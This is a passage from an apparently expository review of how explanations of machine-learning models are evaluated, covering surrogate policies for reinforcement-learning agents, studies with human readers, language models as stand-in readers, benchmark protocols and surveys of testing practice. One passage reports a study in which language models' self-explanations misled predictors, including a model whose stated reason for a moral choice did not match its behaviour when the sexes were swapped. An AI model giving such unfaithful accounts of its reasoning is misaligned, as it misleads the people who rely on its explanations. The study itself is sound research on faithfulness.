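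SILVER, a 2025 method by Peilang Li, Umer Siddique and Yongcan Cao, builds surrogates from SHAP values, but only for simple tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends it to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. A neural network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers. The method then computes SHAP values for each state and sorts them into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it finds a state about halfway between them and labels it with the action the original policy would take there. Finally, it fits a tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these labeled states.

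In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression chose the same action as the original agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched the original agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher.

Nine actions make 36 pairs and 18 make 153, so each surrogate was trained on at most 153 states, all chosen because they lie between clusters. Low agreement on ordinary play is therefore not surprising. Some of the disagreements may also be harmless, because different joystick commands can have the same effect at a given moment. A test could check for this by counting two actions as equal when they lead to the same next state.

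### ReShap on three environments

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted the surrogates to every state each trained agent visited in 1,000 episodes, instead of selecting boundary states. SHAP values still describe the policy but no longer help to build the surrogate. Besides the two Atari games, they used LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft using four actions and sees eight physical quantities, such as height and vertical speed. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

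| Environment and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

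The A2C agents for the Atari games are missing because each pressed the same button throughout. Any surrogate copies such an agent perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly treat these cases as uninformative. For agents that merely favor one action, agreement should be compared with the same trivial baseline as for loan decisions.

Linear regression failed because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, a problem unrelated to the agents. In LunarLander, actions 1, 2 and 3 fire the left, main and right engines, so a surrogate's prediction midway between left and right selects the main engine. The paper calls predicting actions this way ill-posed. Logistic regression avoids the problem by scoring each action separately.

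The near-perfect scores for trees on the Atari games come from the full, unpruned trees, although the paper prints them cut to three levels for readability. An unpruned tree fitted to so many states can have thousands of leaves. The results therefore show that some tree can imitate these agents, but not that the printed three-level trees can.

On LunarLander with DQN, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much. The percentages exaggerate this difference if the agent's own return is close to zero. Suppose the agent earns 50 points per landing, a policy that acts at random earns −200, and the two surrogates earn 23 and 99. Their returns are 46% and 198% of the agent's. A fairer comparison measures the gain over random play,

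$$\frac{G_g - G_r}{G_f - G_r},$$

where $G_f$, $G_g$ and $G_r$ are the returns of the original, the surrogate and the random policy. The surrogates then score 89% and 120%. Plain ratios are worse still when all rewards are negative, because a surrogate that doubles the original's losses gets 200%.

### ORCAID on nine control tasks

Many agents' actions are numbers, such as how hard to push or turn, so a surrogate can almost never match them exactly. Fidelity is then usually measured as the mean squared difference between the agent's actions and the surrogate's. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates for such agents on nine simulated tasks, from driving a car out of a valley to making a two-legged robot run.

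ORCAID grows a tree whose splits can use weighted sums of several features and whose leaves each contain a linear formula. It then merges neighboring leaves if one formula fits both well enough. To correct errors that build up over an episode, it uses DAgger, a procedure that runs the surrogate, collects the original policy's actions for the states where the two differ most, and retrains the surrogate on those actions.

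The team trained three policies per task, fitted three surrogates of each type to each policy, and ran every surrogate for 1,000 episodes. They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older program that learns if-then rules, each with a linear formula. All methods used DAgger. Each cell below gives the return relative to the original policy, the test error in thousandths, and the size, which is roughly the number of coefficients and conditions in the model. Errors can be compared only within a row.

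| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 17, 24 | 99%, 20, 185 | 97%, 22, 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 24, 59 | 93%, 37, 1,625 | 95%, 21, 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 71, 316 | 39%, 102, 4,099 | 88%, 64, 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 15, 19 | 85%, 7, 848 | 82%, 8, 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 12, 146 | 5%, 42, 4,147 | 69%, 12, 1,595 |
| Reacher | 80%, 3, 457 | 56%, 7, 3,328 | 81%, 2, 4,820 |
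| Swimmer | 90%, 59, 62 | 95%, 58, 2,384 | 101%, 36, 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89%, 51, 720 | 17%, 56, 4,238 | 86%, 46, 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 51, 3,215 | 47%, 72, 6,032 | 85%, 42, 7,500 |

ORCAID had a lower error than ordinary trees on seven of nine tasks, but Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID on seven tasks and tied on one. These results only partly support Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' claim that ORCAID represents the original policies more accurately than the existing methods. ORCAID's advantage over Cubist is that its models were between 1.2 and 45 times smaller, though a model of size 3,215 is still too large to understand at a glance.

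The table also confirms that error is a poor guide to return. On the Inverted Double Pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the original's return and Cubist earned 69% (with a standard error of 14 points). Small errors at the wrong moment can topple the poles, and an average over states gives those moments no extra weight. On Hopper, a fourth method, RuleFit, had a larger error than the ordinary tree (77 against 56) but earned 85% of the original's return, compared with 17% for the tree.

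Choosing a surrogate by its error can therefore mean rejecting one that performs the task better. On the Inverted Pendulum, Cubist with a single rule had an error of 17, a size of 4 and 101% of the original's return. Adding a second rule reduced the error to 12 but also reduced the return to 63%. The table reports a four-rule version, which had an even lower error, so on this task the comparison makes Cubist look larger and less successful than it was with one rule.

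### What the reader studies tested

Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 participants for ReShap. Both studies showed participants a decision tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, asked them to work out the agent's action in four states, and timed their responses. They also asked how much participants trusted the tree. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so the task tested whether people could follow the tree. A participant could get every answer right even if the tree misdescribed the agent.

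ReShap's study also appears to have used questions about Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, in which case the answers are not evidence about ReShap's. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The corresponding example from the earlier tree uses those features, with thresholds in the thousands. The ReShap tree for this agent splits first on feature 13, at 0.81, and the worked example continues with features 7 and 11. Neither tree is easy to interpret, as both papers acknowledge, because the features are unnamed numbers from a neural network.

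Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a human study for future work and had six language models rate the surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. For Pendulum, ORCAID averaged 4.0 and an ordinary tree averaged 1.7; the tree takes more than 200 lines to print. For Half Cheetah, the tree scored slightly higher, at 3.0 against 2.6. Several questions were about whether the surrogate has too many regions or parameters, so the ratings partly repeat the size comparison. The language models did not have to predict any actions and saw no performance figures, so their ratings are evidence of how readable the rules look, but not of whether the rules describe the policy accurately.

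### Explaining the agent or replacing it

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* argues that whether a surrogate should outperform the agent depends on the surrogate's purpose, following a 2004 paper by Zhi-Hua Zhou on rules extracted from neural networks. If the aim is to replace the agent with something readable, the surrogate is judged by its return, and fidelity is irrelevant. If the agent will stay in use, a surrogate that outperforms it is a bad result because it can hide the agent's weaknesses.

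The logistic regression for the LunarLander DQN agent earned almost twice the agent's return, so it may well be worth using in the agent's place. But it chose a different action from the agent in 27% of states, and anyone who used it to predict how well the agent lands would be too optimistic.

Return can still count against an explanation, because a surrogate that earns far more or far less than the original can't behave like it over whole episodes. Similar returns show much less, since very different policies can earn the same amount. Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which suits a surrogate meant to replace the original better than one meant to explain it. ORCAID's training also favors replacement, since it concentrates on states that the surrogate reaches, some of which the original may never visit. Because the training also discards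 a retrained version whose return is lower, a high return is weak evidence of faithfulness.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* argues that there is no coherent compromise between building a white-box agent and interpreting a black-box one. That seems right for choosing what to optimize, but a surrogate that outperforms the agent can still help an analyst find the agent's faults. The analyst can look for states where the two policies choose different actions and check whether taking the surrogate's action there raises the return.

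Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used symmetry in a similar way. They took a rule from a surrogate, mirrored its conditions, and let it override the original policy wherever the mirrored conditions held. In Swimmer, this improved the return in 61% of trials with ORCAID's rules, by at most 4.2%, and in 56% of trials with rules from ordinary trees, by at most 3.3%. An improvement reveals a weakness in the policy whether or not the original rule described the policy well.

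### What to report for each environment

A report should say whether the surrogate is meant to explain the agent or replace it, and should then give the agreement and the return separately. For the car and its surrogate "always go straight", with one point per centered step, the main entries would be:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement on states the original visits | 98% |
| Agreement of the best constant action on those states | 98% |
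| Agreement when a gust hits | 0% |
| Agreement on states the surrogate reaches | 42% |
| Median time of the first disagreement | Step 35 |
| Return over 100 steps, original and surrogate | 100 and 42 |

The second and third rows show that the surrogate has learned nothing about steering, which is not apparent from the 98% in the first row. For numerical actions, mean squared difference replaces agreement, and the baseline is still the best constant action. The report should also give the return of a random policy and the size of the surrogate that was scored, not the size of a pruned version printed for readers.

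A report should give the results for each environment separately, because an average would hide failures like the ordinary tree's result of 5% on the Inverted Double Pendulum. It should also give the number of separately trained policies, because several surrogates of one policy are not independent cases, and neither are repeated splits of one dataset.

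## Testing explanations with human readers

The lender's surrogate tree could pass every test described so far, and managers might still be unable to use it to predict which applications the model will refuse. They may misread a threshold, forget a branch or stop partway down the tree. The usual check is a simulatability test, which measures how well people can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes.

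### Running a simulatability test

*ConSim* (2025) divides the test into an introduction, a learning phase and an evaluation phase. For the lender, the steps could be:

1. Assign managers at random to two groups. Explain the task and the features to both, and give only one group the tree.
2. Show both groups the same sample applications with the model's decisions.
3. Show both groups new applications without the decisions, and ask what the model would decide.
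4. Compare the two groups' average accuracy.

The correct answers have to come from the black box, not from the surrogate that Qian and colleagues scored their participants against.

The choice of test cases can decide the result. As with label agreement, a reader who always answers "approve" scores well if the model refuses few applicants, so half the cases should be refusals. A balanced test can also reveal a weak surrogate. The tree in the earlier example agreed with its model on 94% of applications but on only half the refusals, so a manager who followed it perfectly would score about 74% on a balanced test.

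People can also score well by knowing the subject. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used models that were 80% to 90% accurate on beer reviews and news articles. A participant who classified every text correctly would have matched the model that often without learning anything about it. If the model is wrong on half the test cases, this strategy scores only 50%.

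Participants in that study first classified the texts themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output, so both the question and the information changed between the two steps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead compares people's predictions of the model before and after they see explanations. Some of the improvement may still come from practice, which could be checked by comparison with a separate group that sees no explanations.

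The number of participants needed depends on how much people differ. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planned for 50 people per group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 17 points. In the group with the most accurate explanations, the standard deviation was 24 points, and a difference of 6.6 points from the next group was inconclusive. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points would require about 125 people per group. Asking each person more questions helps less than adding participants, just as adding splits of one dataset helps less than adding datasets.

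### Trees and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested global surrogates on 340 people recruited online. They trained small neural networks to grade wine and to separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, using six features for each task. Participants received a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or the two alternating at random. They predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, with feedback after each. In another 40 trials, they changed one feature to try to flip the answer. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

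The forward test cases were balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The surrogate trees agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so following a tree perfectly would score 90%. With the tree visible, participants scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. Someone who followed the tree correctly in 72% of trials and guessed in the rest would get the mushroom score. With the tree hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets.

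Hiding the weights made no significant difference to people's scores. On the wine data, people who recalled the weights from memory scored 72.3%, well above those who recalled a tree. On the mushroom data, people who could see the weights scored 65.6%, well below those who could see a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better on the mushroom data because those data are less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. Neither format is better in general, and a lender should test the tree under the conditions managers will use it in.

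The experiment had no group that never saw an explanation. In the trials that hid the explanation, participants had seen it in other trials and had learned from feedback, so their scores don't show how much the explanation added. A comprehension check excluded 300 people, nearly half of those who took it, so the results may be too optimistic for ordinary readers.

Changing the network's answer was harder. On wine, people given weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and people given trees in 26.8%, while on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. The surrogates probably caused some of the failures. Someone who moves a value just past the tree's threshold has used the tree correctly, but the network's answer may not change until the value moves further. In the team's simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the surrogates' boundaries were in the wrong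 places despite their 90% fidelity on existing cases.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

Predicting a model's behavior is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to rely on the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it does in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The models were linear formulas for New York apartment prices, so people who saw the coefficients saw the model itself, not a surrogate.

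In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either no model or a model with two or eight features and visible or hidden coefficients. The researchers constrained the models to give the same predictions for the ordinary test apartments, so only the presentation differed. Participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

Participants who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than participants who used an eight-feature model with a hidden formula ($p = 0.5$), although the models were generally more accurate than the participants.

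The last test apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 per bathroom, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. In the third, people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and the researchers found no such difference. In the fourth, the difference appeared again, but it disappeared when people were told in a message that the apartment was unusual.

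Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. For the lender, a warning on unusual applications may therefore prevent more mistakes than a diagram of the model. A test with human readers should include some cases that the model gets badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put such cases last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

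### How accurate the explanation has to be

A more faithful explanation does not necessarily help people more. To measure how faithfulness relates to helpfulness, Baer and colleagues simulated an AI that sorted curves into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made the important stretch hard to find without help. A heat map highlighted part of each curve, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighted area fell on the important stretch. The 200 participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

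| Highlighted area on the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. Someone guessing would score that high about 0.6% of the time, so these people had clearly learned something, but 11 of the 23 could not describe the pattern correctly. Many others scored near chance. In the 55% group, scores had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, barely more than the 11 points that guessing would produce, so most of this group had probably learned nothing.

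An improvement from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference to these readers, though it would look substantial in a table of faithfulness scores. The thresholds won't carry over to the fidelity of a surrogate tree, because each heat map explained a single case. The study also had no group without heat maps, so it cannot show whether poor highlighting misled people or just failed to help them.

### Satisfaction and trust

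People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In the same experiment, the 55% group predicted the AI's decisions hardly better than chance, yet 37% of its members agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among participants who saw perfect highlighting, 59% agreed. Averaged across the four groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with accuracy.

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared global and local explanations of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The 42 participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and chose the explanation they trusted most. One of the methods, Anchors, gives a rule that applies to a group of similar cases.

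| Explanation | Average satisfaction | Chosen as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (global) | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
| Decision tree (global) | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchors (group of cases) | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| LIME (local) | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

Cesarini and colleagues concluded that global explanations were more satisfying and trustworthy but less practical than local ones. They measured practicality by how quickly people classified reviews with and without an explanation, and Anchors did best. But participants were judging the reviews, not predicting the model's output, and a quick answer can be wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about which explanation helps people understand a model.

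The reasons participants gave suggest that they trusted explanations they found plausible. Some who chose the decision tree, for example, said that its words were related to the movie. The logistic regression was also the most faithful global explanation, matching the model on at least 99% of reviews, but participants had no way to check this. Its high fidelity isn't surprising, because the black box was a linear classifier.

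High trust is desirable only when it is warranted. People should have trusted the model less on the apartment with three bathrooms, and an explanation that raised their trust there would have done harm. A study should therefore report satisfaction, trust and prediction accuracy separately, and measure trust partly by whether people override the model when it is wrong.

### Language models as stand-in readers

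Some researchers now give the explanations to language models instead of people. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this approach to test whether language models explain their own answers faithfully. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Five predictor models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer to a similar question that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

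$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

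Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes were less helpful, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models lack. But the substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information another model could supply. Each explanation also covers only a single answer, so success on a patient who differs in two features doesn't show that the explanation describes the model over a whole population.

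A language model standing in for a human reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test cases so that always choosing the correct class would score 50%. Given only the task description and class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifiers' mistakes before seeing any explanation. On one set of biographies, an explanation that linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry scored the same as one that contrasted it with scholarship and professors.

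Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" also lets an explanation score well without showing how the classifier works. The best-scoring explanation in that test simply revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several stand-ins, and choosing tasks that those stand-ins can't easily solve on their own. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may make better use of explanations.

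*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained stand-in for human readers: a model with the same architecture as the explained model, trained to predict that model's outputs from texts and their explanations. The stand-in could learn to exploit patterns in the explanations that no person would notice.

If a stand-in predicts the model's behavior better with an explanation than without it, and the explanation doesn't just leak the answer, the explanation contains usable information about that behavior. Researchers can therefore use stand-ins to screen many explanations before a study with people. But stand-ins can't show whether a manager will remember the tree, overlook an odd application or trust the model too much, unless researchers have checked the stand-ins against people on the same task.

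Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared people with a cognitive model that has limited memory and weighs accuracy against time. Across 12 conditions, the model's average forward accuracy came within about 1.8 percentage points of people's. However, they had fitted the model to each participant's own answers, so the match doesn't show that it could predict how new people would do. Asking people directly need not cost much. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total.

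## Existing protocols and why the evidence is thin

Several groups have published protocols for evaluating explanations, so researchers don't have to design every test themselves. But most were written for local explanations, and literature reviews suggest that many authors do very little testing.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) proposes the broadest scheme, Co-12. It has twelve properties, whose names all begin with "co". The last column below applies each property to the invented lender's eight-leaf tree.

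| Property | General question | Question about the lender's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? | Does the model really use income where the tree splits on it? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behavior does it cover? | How often do the tree and the model agree? |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Does a second run of the software give the same tree? |
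| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Do nearly identical applicants get similar predictions? |
| Contrastivity | Does it answer "why not?" and "what if?" | Can a refused applicant find a branch that leads to approval? |
| Covariate complexity | Are its features understandable? | Does it split on income or on an unnamed score? |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Are eight leaves few enough? |
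| Composition | Is the format clear? | Is a diagram easier to follow than a list of rules? |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate probabilities? | Does each leaf show how often the tree is wrong there? |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Does it help managers with their actual decisions? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Do credit officers find the splits sensible? |
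| Controllability | Can the user influence it? | Can a manager ask for a more detailed branch? |

In Co-12, correctness means faithfulness and coherence means plausibility. Nauta and colleagues want researchers to measure the two separately. They classify surrogate fidelity under completeness, so under their scheme a paper that reports 95% fidelity has not established correctness. Co-12 includes 29 types of automated test, with at least one for each property, but it doesn't specify datasets or passing scores. Nauta and colleagues accept any trade-off between properties if researchers justify it well enough.

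The number of metrics has kept growing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected automated metrics from 362 publications, without restricting the type of explanation, and sorted them into 41 groups.

### Toolkits, benchmarks and checklists

Quantus is a software library with 27 metrics for feature attributions, and its users choose the data and models. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) also provides the data and models. It has seven real tabular datasets and a synthetic one, with a neural network and a logistic regression already trained on each. It scores six local attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on eleven metrics of faithfulness, stability and fairness (one passage of the paper gives 22 metrics). Fairness here means that the explanations are equally good for majority and minority groups.

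An accurate model may rely on features that are merely correlated with those that determine the labels, so a correct explanation of the model may not match the formula behind the labels. This problem also affects simulations for global methods. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it in their synthetic dataset by generating well-separated clusters of points with independent features inside each cluster, and they prove that any accurate model must then follow the known explanation. However, the clusters lack the correlations that cause serious problems for importance methods. Each cluster also has its own set of relevant features, so the benchmark's known explanations are local.

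M4, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, covers photographs and film reviews, again with local attributions only. It groups metrics by the correct answer they need. Some need none, because they perturb the input and watch the prediction. Others use a synthetic answer, such as a painted patch that determines the label. A third kind uses a "pseudo ground truth", the average explanation over a set $M$ of trained models:

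$$\text{PScore}(x) = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{g \in M} A(x, g),\; A(x, f)\Big),$$

where $A(x, f)$ is the list of attributions for model $f$ on input $x$. This score rewards agreement with other models, which is a different thing from faithfulness. Suppose that two features are exact copies, eight of nine models use the first, and the ninth uses the second. Correct explanations of the eight score 0.99, and the equally correct explanation of the ninth scores 0.12.

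*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a benchmark for global methods. It runs more than 22 small tests on more than 16 explanation programs, some of which explain the whole model and others single cases. Each test checks for a pattern that any correct explanation should show, such as equal importance for two features with symmetric roles. Tests on which two opposite answers could both be defended are left out. Every program runs once, with default settings and no fixed random seed, because that is how ordinary users run it. With only one run, a program that fails a test one time in five will usually pass. *Compare-xAI* then combines the scores into a single number, in which good results on simplicity can make up for poor ones on fidelity.

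*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one of two recent proposals on reporting, has a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Authors should state the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, how the method treats missing features, and how it samples. They should also report the method's mathematical guarantees, its random seeds and approximation error, the result of a sanity check (such as whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized), at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and the known failures that apply. The checklist excludes global rule extraction by design. It also accepts infidelity as a faithfulness score, although in tests by Selbæk and Hammer that metric usually gave shuffled curves better scores than intact ones.

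*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a form for anyone who introduces a new metric. Its most useful field is "gaming risk", which describes how a method could score well without being any better. The sample card covers the deletion test for heat maps. A method could pass that test by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, which can lower the model's confidence even if those pixels weren't important to its prediction.

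Official guidance is recent and general. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology named explanation accuracy as one of four principles of explainable AI. In September 2025, two international standards bodies published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It aims to describe approaches and methods that serve the various people who need explanations. It has a section on global methods applied after training, and about two of its more than 60 pages cover how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations. Regulation B has a more concrete requirement that US lenders' refusal notices be accurate, but it concerns single decisions.

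| Protocol | What it provides | Does it cover global explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-12 | Properties and types of test | Yes, including surrogate fidelity |
| Quantus | Metrics | No, feature attributions only |
| OpenXAI | Tabular data, models, metrics, rankings | No |
| M4 | Images, text, models, metrics | No |
| Compare-xAI | Small tests with expected patterns | Partly, for feature importance |
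| *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | Reporting checklist | No |
| Evaluation cards | Reporting form for metrics | Yes, as one field to fill in |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Description of approaches | Yes, in one section |

None of these offers a ready-made set of datasets and models for scoring a surrogate tree or an effect curve, so anyone who wants to test one has to assemble their own.

### Three counts of how often researchers test

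Nauta and colleagues also counted what authors had done. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) and *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) report later counts.

| Count | Papers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an explanation method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | People read each paper | 33% showed only examples, 58% measured something, 22% ran a user study |
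| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from about a decade in Scopus, a database of publications | Keyword search, then people read 253 papers | 0.7% tested explanations with people |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2025 | A language model answered 20 questions about each paper | 56% claimed a faithfulness test, 11% included a user study |

The rates of testing with people range from 0.7% to 22%, mostly because the three teams counted different things.

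Nauta and colleagues started from 606 papers with words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" in the title. They dropped workshop papers and other companion items, which left 494. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a model, and 312 introduced one. A title search misses papers that only mention "transparency" or "feature attribution", and the reviewers skipped appendices, where authors may put extra experiments. Both choices could affect the percentages.

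The 58% figure is also easy to overinterpret. Of the roughly 180 papers that measured something, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, which is a measure of plausibility. Of the user studies, 23% involved domain experts in a real application, or about 5% of all the papers. Evaluation did improve in that the share of papers with only examples fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

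The 0.7% is a lower bound, and probably a very low one. Suh and colleagues first collected the 18,254 English papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar phrase, leaving out reviews and workshop papers. They then searched those titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers, of which 128 had actually tested explanations with people. They counted the other 18,001 as having no such evidence, without reading them. The search terms do not include "participants" or even "user study", so a paper whose abstract uses only those words is counted among them. The total also includes papers that merely apply an existing method. Suh and colleagues reasonably point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but that would be fairly close to the 11% from the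 newest count.

Of the 128 papers reviewed, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some studies had two or three experts, and many relied on college students when the intended users were doctors or pilots. Many papers evaluated a method only by asking whether it was explainable, yes or no, or by comparing it with an obviously worse alternative.

Moshkovitz and colleagues counted claims without judging the quality of the faithfulness tests. They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, but with so few checks, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. At a 12% error rate, false positives alone could produce the 11% figure for user studies, although whether a paper has a user study is probably one of the easier questions. The difference between 22% and 11% is not evidence of a decline, because the two reviews cover different conferences,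 and Nauta and colleagues found large differences between conferences.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that only 5% of 381 papers focused on evaluation. This appears to be the 5% that Nauta and colleagues attribute to a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada, so it would describe the field as it was by 2018.

Nobody seems to have repeated any of the three counts with the original method, although Suh and colleagues published their search terms and Nauta and colleagues their labeled papers. None of the counts gives a separate rate for global explanations, but these are a minority in Nauta and colleagues' set, where 64% of papers explained single predictions, 30% described some global property of a model, and few built a surrogate. Among the 49 papers that only applied or evaluated existing methods, 82% dealt with single predictions. The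 independent evidence on global methods is therefore probably thinner than the overall figures suggest.

### Missing ground truth

Researchers most readily attribute the thin evidence to the lack of correct explanations for real data. Dembinsky and colleagues list this among the main difficulties, and it does make importance rankings hard to evaluate. Ayad and colleagues had no true importances for the Adult census data, so they compared methods on other qualities. LIME scored best on consistency and worst on stability, and they could not determine from the data which result mattered more.

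When ground truth is missing, researchers can build test cases with known answers, but few did. Of the 361 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review, the reference lists name 18 that used synthetic data with a known answer and seven that explained a readable model. About 60 compared explanations with what people expected to see. A surrogate doesn't need a constructed answer, because its output can be compared with the black box's output for any input. Counterfactual rules can also be checked against the black box, so missing ground truth can't explain why either would be published untested.

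Tests with known answers can also be too easy. In M4's test with painted patches on a standard image network, three attribution methods scored 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998, which shows that they work but not which is best.

### Conflicting criteria and computing cost

Faithfulness criteria can conflict in theory, and M4 shows that they also conflict in practice. Across all its combinations of models and methods, the strongest correlation between two metrics was about 0.6, and several pairs of metrics had a correlation near zero. On one image network, each of the three methods ranked first on at least one of five metrics.

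Part of this conflict arises because some metrics are better than others. One of M4's scores is the average fall in the model's confidence as the most important pixels are removed. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, scored 0.63 on it, but a random heat map scored 0.60. Including a random baseline would have revealed this weakness in the metric. Another score compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. On that score, Grad-CAM got 0.42 and the random map got 0.01.

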